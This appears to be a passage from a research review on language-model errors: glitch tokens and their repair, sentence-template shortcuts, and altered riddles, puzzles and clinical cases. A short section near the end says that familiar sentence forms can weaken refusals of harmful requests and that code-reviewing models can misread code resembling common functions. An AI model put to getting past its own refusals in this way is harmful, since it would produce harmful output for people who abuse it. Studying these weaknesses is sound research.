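The two Llama models help separate these explanations because they share a vocabulary and were presumably trained on much the same text. The larger model has 56% fewer entries that fail only the length test, but only 14% fewer that fail the repetition test. Greater ability seems to fix much of the counting problem, even when tokens appear about as often in training. Repetition failures therefore look like a better, though imperfect, sign of under-training.

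Mistral-7B also gives reason to doubt that rarity causes most failures. It has the highest failure rate of the ten models but the smallest vocabulary, with 32,000 entries, which leaves less room for obscure strings. Land and Bartolo found that large vocabularies tend to contain more under-trained tokens, and they confirmed only 53 in a later version of Mistral-7B.

Some reports of glitch tokens in current models are also mistaken. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as evidence that Claude Opus 5 has them. But Hruss describes a prompt of ordinary words that refers to text below and then ends without including any. Claude apparently fills in the missing text, which has nothing to do with an under-trained vocabulary entry.

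### Why deleting merges harms normal words

One way to try to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it, so that the model reads two smaller tokens instead. Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 36.8% of them in Llama and 40.7% in Qwen, but the overall failure rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama and from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen.

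Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones, so deleting a glitch token can break a normal token that depends on it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" to form "Infrastructure". Without the merge that creates "rastructure", "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens and fails the tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions fixed about 8,100 entries and broke about 10,300. Deleting more of the merges that lead to each glitch token broke still more normal entries.

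### Swapping in other tokens for the same text

GlitchPatch runs after the unmodified tokenizer has divided a prompt, and replaces any known glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" still becomes one token, because the tokenizer has already merged "rastructure" into it before GlitchPatch looks for glitch tokens.

Tang and colleagues choose each replacement in advance:

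1. They list the ways to build the string from entries that passed all three tests, adding at most eight tokens.
2. They rank these by how often the pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail in a few extra prompts.
3. They try the best eight in full prompts, rewarding each failure that a replacement fixes and penalising each new one more heavily.
4. They keep the winner only if it also passes four prompts that played no part in choosing it.

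This fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models and cut the average failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best of three methods that alter a model's internal workings fixed 70.73%. No normal entry got worse when tested alone, because the program never replaces normal entries. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens could not be fixed because the vocabulary had no other way to spell them.

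The practical benefit of the repair depends on how often glitch tokens appear. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them in questions about named things, sentences to copy and pieces of code. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. They don't report accuracy on the same tasks with ordinary strings, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error the tokens cause. In four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, and the repair changed whether the answer was right in seven of the 489 cases where it applied. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also links glitch tokens to unsafe output, which gives developers another reason to repair them.

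Prevention may be simpler for a new model. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to a merge.

### What the repair implies

GlitchPatch changes none of the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to handle most of these strings in another form. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons, so it had learned about the library but could not retrieve that information from the single token. GlitchPatch restored the relevant answer for the version without the space.

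This means the model learned too little about the token itself, not necessarily about the thing it names. It also suggests that the failures arise mostly when the model reads the token. The repair changes only the input, yet it fixed 82.2% of the entries that had failed repetition, so the models could usually write the string once they could read it. The optimiser bias that Kar describes affects what a model writes, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures.

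Splitting a glitch token also helps the models use the string as context, which requires no spelling. Tang and colleagues compared how well the models predicted the same 32 tokens of ordinary text after a glitch token, with and without this repair. The repair lowered the average loss on that text by 3.8%. Splitting a token makes its letters easier to see, which could help with spelling and counting, but that doesn't explain the better predictions.

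Smaller pieces are not always better, either. The table shows the percentage of glitch tokens fixed by three ways of splitting them.

| Replacement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tokens that merged to form it | 38.4 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Single characters or bytes, with no length limit | 47.6 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| The sequence that GlitchPatch chose | 85.0 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

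Single characters and bytes include some of the most common tokens, but they fixed only about half of the failures. Even when every piece is common in training, the pieces may rarely appear in that order, which could also be why "Infrastructure" failed as three tokens. Tang and colleagues chose the pieces by how well they worked and did not count how often each occurs in training. Most are plausibly more common than the tokens they replace, but the results don't establish this.

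Counting how often each token appears in OLMo's training text would help test whether under-training causes these failures. Researchers could run all three tests on OLMo's vocabulary and see which failures are concentrated among rare tokens. If under-training is the cause, repetition failures should become much less common as the count rises, even among strings of the same length, and the successful replacements should consist of tokens with higher counts. If spelling and length failures are just as common among frequent tokens, the 17% and 12% figures include many entries that fail for reasons other than rarity.

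## Can familiar patterns mislead a model?

A word-substitution attack succeeds when a model changes an answer that should have stayed the same. Familiar wording can cause the opposite error, in which a model gives the usual answer even though a changed detail has made it wrong. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, but a model may still answer as if there were a trick.

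Errors of this kind are the best support for the view that models use frequency in place of inference. The altered riddle contains no rare words and requires almost no knowledge, so a gap in what the model has learned is unlikely to explain the error. As in TrapQA's questions and the bias-adversarial entailment cases, a common association favors a wrong answer. But McCoy and colleagues' account predicts the same errors, because the usual answer has a high prior probability.

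### Sentence forms as clues

A model may respond to the grammatical form of a sentence as well as its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur often in training text. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence but no meaning, and a model still answered "France".

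They suspected that models learn to link a template with a subject area, or domain, such as geography. A template $\tau$ can become a misleading clue to a domain *d* if it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole:

$$P(\tau\mid d)\gg P(\tau)$$

If a template accounts for 30% of the questions about geography but only 2% of all questions, a model can guess from the template alone that a question is about geography. The guess will be wrong when someone uses the same template to ask about food.

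The researchers wrote five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Keeps the template | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

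They infer that a model relies on syntax only if two conditions both hold. The model must do well on prompts that keep the meaning, which shows that it has learned the task. Its score must also fall sharply when the same facts appear in a template from another domain. They define the score for a domain as

$$R(d)=\mathbb{E}\big[M(e\mid p^-)+M(e\mid p^+)\big]$$

where *M* is the probability that the model gives to the expected answer *e*, $p^+$ is a prompt that keeps the meaning, and $p^-$ is one that keeps only the template. They call this score a risk, because half of it comes from giving the expected answer to questions that no longer ask for it.

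### Training models on one template per relation

Shaib and colleagues built a training set from facts in Wikipedia to control what the models learned. It has 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects, covering 17 types of relation, such as a place's country or a person's occupation. Each type of relation had its own sentence template, which connected two things without specifying how they were related, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

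They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples. The table shows how often the models gave the expected answer when a fact appeared in its own domain's template and when it appeared in another domain's template.

| Version | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
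| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Even the largest model fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another domain, so greater size did not help. Post-training on instructions, which the models in the table had gone through, did not help either. Without it, the largest model fell from 0.94 to 0.37.

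These models clearly learned to use the template, but it was the only clue to which relation a sentence was about. In one test, the researchers put Catalonia into the template for what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", which they marked wrong because they expected "Spain". Given the model's training, "province" was a sensible answer. Ordinary questions contain words such as "where" and "located" that show what is being asked, so a model trained on them has less need to depend on their grammar.

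The syntactic explanation also doesn't easily account for the scores on nonsense prompts. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, the disfluent prompts should have done about as well as the exact ones, but they scored between 0.13 and 0.24 in their own templates. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of the controlled results. The high antonym scores seem to be better evidence that form can override meaning, but one antonym prompt effectively keeps the original meaning. It says that a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with its country. To lack a detachment is to be attached, so the original answer is still reasonable.

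### A test for finished models

Outsiders seldom know which templates a finished model saw with which facts. The researchers' test uses the model's own successes to estimate this:

1. Take templates from a public set of training instructions, or find common ones with software.
2. Put each input into every template and see which ones the model answers correctly.
3. For that input, treat the templates it got right as in-domain and the others as cross-domain. Leave out inputs that it got right in every template.
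4. Write synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrased versions of every template, and compare the scores for the two groups.

The test used FlanV2, a collection that fits existing datasets into fixed templates. One task was to label the sentiment of short messages as positive, negative or neutral. Another was to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Guessing would score about 0.33 on either. Each cell below gives the in-domain score followed by the cross-domain score.

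| Model | Sentiment, synonym | Sentiment, antonym | Entailment, synonym | Entailment, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.35, 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.72 |

These results are mixed. OLMo-2's sentiment score with synonyms fell by 0.37, but its antonym scores were low even in-domain, and it scored only 0.15 on disfluent sentiment prompts. Under the researchers' scheme, a model that does well with synonyms but badly with antonyms and nonsense is relying on particular words, not syntax. GPT-4o scored higher on entailment with meaningless instructions than with meaningful ones, which fits neither explanation. Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain sentiment scores are all close to multiples of one sixth, so they may come from very few cases.

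The method also creates some of the gap. It sorts templates by whether the model succeeded with them, then tests close rewordings of the same templates. If one instruction is clearer than another, its synonym version will probably be clearer too. Any model sensitive to wording would then score higher in-domain, whatever the cause of that sensitivity.

Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they could confirm training on these datasets only for OLMo-2. They did not test reasoning models.

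### Whether the model just recalls the pair

Perhaps a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because it links Paris with France regardless of the other words. The researchers reply that a model relying only on this link would score highly on all five versions and in every template. The scores of the models they trained fell from 0.94 to 0.40, so the link cannot fully explain those models' answers. It could still explain many of the expected answers they gave when the score was 0.40. It is also the simplest explanation of the Paris example on its own, since "Paris" is the only informative word in the prompt.

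The researchers think recall does explain Llama-4-Maverick's entailment results, which hardly changed between domains. But a model that had only memorised its answers should have scored equally well with antonyms and synonyms, and Llama-4 scored 0.53 with antonyms and 0.84 with synonyms. A model that was partly following the instructions would produce that pattern too.

### Riddles without the trick

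Altered versions of well-known questions give clearer evidence, because people can answer them too. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the Internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became correct. For instance, they changed "has keys but can't open locks", which describes a piano, to "has keys and can open locks", which describes a locksmith.

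They gave the original and altered riddles to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

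The researchers tested which riddles had been memorised by showing the models the first 40% of each original and asking for the rest. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Originals completed almost word for word | Correct, original | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
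| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more often it got the original right and the altered version wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of answering the altered version correctly by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%. But good recall doesn't always lead to this error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles, yet Gemini did better than people on the altered ones, while Claude got about two thirds of them wrong.

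The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because a person who has never heard the cowboy riddle has no usual answer to be misled by. The low human score on the original riddles suggests that many were new to the participants, and the researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. People who know a riddle well might well miss the change too.

The models also answered without extended reasoning. More thinking sharply reduced some models' errors in TrapQA, and it could do the same here.

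Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since most questions that look like riddles have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question in front of them needs one. This is a fair criticism of the answers, but it doesn't rule out the Princeton account, because a strong prior and a careless reading of the prompt would produce this failure. The wording of some altered riddles also suggests a trick. One asks "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, which is an odd question. Even with such wording, four out of five human answers to the altered riddles were right.

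### Puzzles and trick questions

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved the standard versions almost perfectly. On the variations, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The researchers report that people did better. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons before it answers. It solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But they are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

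Some of these variations are hard for reasons unrelated to memory. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat rules this out. The solver has to think of a bald dog instead, which takes more ingenuity than adding one day to Sunday.

Newer models have done much better on trick questions in general. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. In November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. With only nine people in the comparison, the remaining gap of under two points means little, and later versions of Claude Fable may have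 closed it. The test doesn't pair its questions with familiar originals, so the scores show general progress but can't isolate the effect of familiar answers.

### Clinical cases

The same kind of error could harm patients. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 medical questions in which the usual response is wrong. In one, a patient born without a brain takes a drug that prevents clotting. In exam questions, such drugs often lead to bleeding in the brain, which this patient cannot have. About half of the questions also include the option to ask for more information.

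Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. These models date from about the end of 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The physicians' score suggests that some questions were hard or unclear. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not formally shown that the test measures fixation on familiar answers.

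*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design, with 5,383 pairs of matched cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair share most of their details but differ in the symptoms that distinguish two similar diseases, so their correct diagnoses differ. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. That figure measures the quality of the questions, not how well physicians answer them.

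The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. The rate was 51.9% for GPT-5, 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much simpler behaviour could produce these rates. Suppose a model narrows every case down to the right two diseases and then tosses a coin. It would diagnose 50% of the original cases correctly and have a bias trap rate of 50%. GPT-5's figures were 54.3% and 51.9%. There is some sign that GPT-5 favours the original diagnosis, because it gave the correct new diagnosis in only about 29% of the altered cases, compared with 50% for the coin toss. But a model that overlooked the changed symptoms would also favour the original diagnosis, however common each disease was.

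The choice of cases also makes frequency a less obvious cause. Chen and colleagues kept only cases where the source data gave the two leading diagnoses almost equal probability, so those probabilities did not favour the original diagnosis. More relevant to frequency, errors clustered in diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can resemble more common conditions such as anxiety or flu. Researchers could test this directly by changing the evidence in both directions for each pair of diseases. If frequency matters, a model should more often keep a flu diagnosis when the evidence changes to HIV than keep an HIV diagnosis when the evidence changes to flu.

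### Two security findings

Shaib and colleagues also found that familiar sentence forms can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) showed that models reviewing code can misread code that resembles common functions.

### Separating frequency from resemblance

A model could make all of these errors because a question resembles one from its training data, regardless of how often the original appeared there. To show that frequency is the cause, researchers would need to hold the resemblance constant and find that errors rise with the number of times the original appeared.

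The riddle study's recall measure comes close to measuring frequency, since widely copied riddles are easier to recite. But a short or rhyming riddle may also be easier to memorise after a few readings. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) has a similar problem with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. After the researchers removed some of the information in a puzzle, models sometimes gave answers that the remaining text ruled out. The models might have memorised the published answer or fallen back on patterns from widely written languages, and the study does not show which. It suggests using new puzzles in extinct languages, because no model could have memorised their answers.

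Zhang and colleagues' overshadowing experiment varied frequency directly, but with random tokens. A good test on ordinary language would first rule out difficulty as the reason a model fails. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) provides a control for this. It takes 97 well-known puzzles, makes a trivial version of each, and then rewrites the trivial version in a new setting with the same logic. If a model fails only on the trivial version that looks like the famous puzzle, the question can't be too hard for it.

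Researchers could compare famous and obscure puzzles that appear in OLMo's public training text. They would count the copies of each original, check that the model can reproduce it, and then test the model on a version with one detail changed. If resemblance alone causes the errors, the model should fail about equally often on famous and obscure puzzles that it reproduces equally well. If frequency also matters, it should fail more often on the famous ones.

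An experiment that controlled how often each riddle appeared in the training text would be even more convincing. Researchers could invent riddles, insert each one into a model's pretraining text 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times, and then test the model on altered versions of the riddles it had learned. They could also keep 1,000 copies of each original and add 10 or 100 altered versions with their own answers. If errors depended on the ratio of originals to altered versions, adding a modest number of altered versions to the training text might be enough to prevent them.

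Syntactic templates should be tested the same way. In the controlled training set, each template always appeared with the same relation, so the experiment could not show whether models rely more on a template when it is more strongly linked to a relation. Training otherwise identical models with a link that holds 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the time would show this, provided that the words in each sentence also identified the requested fact.
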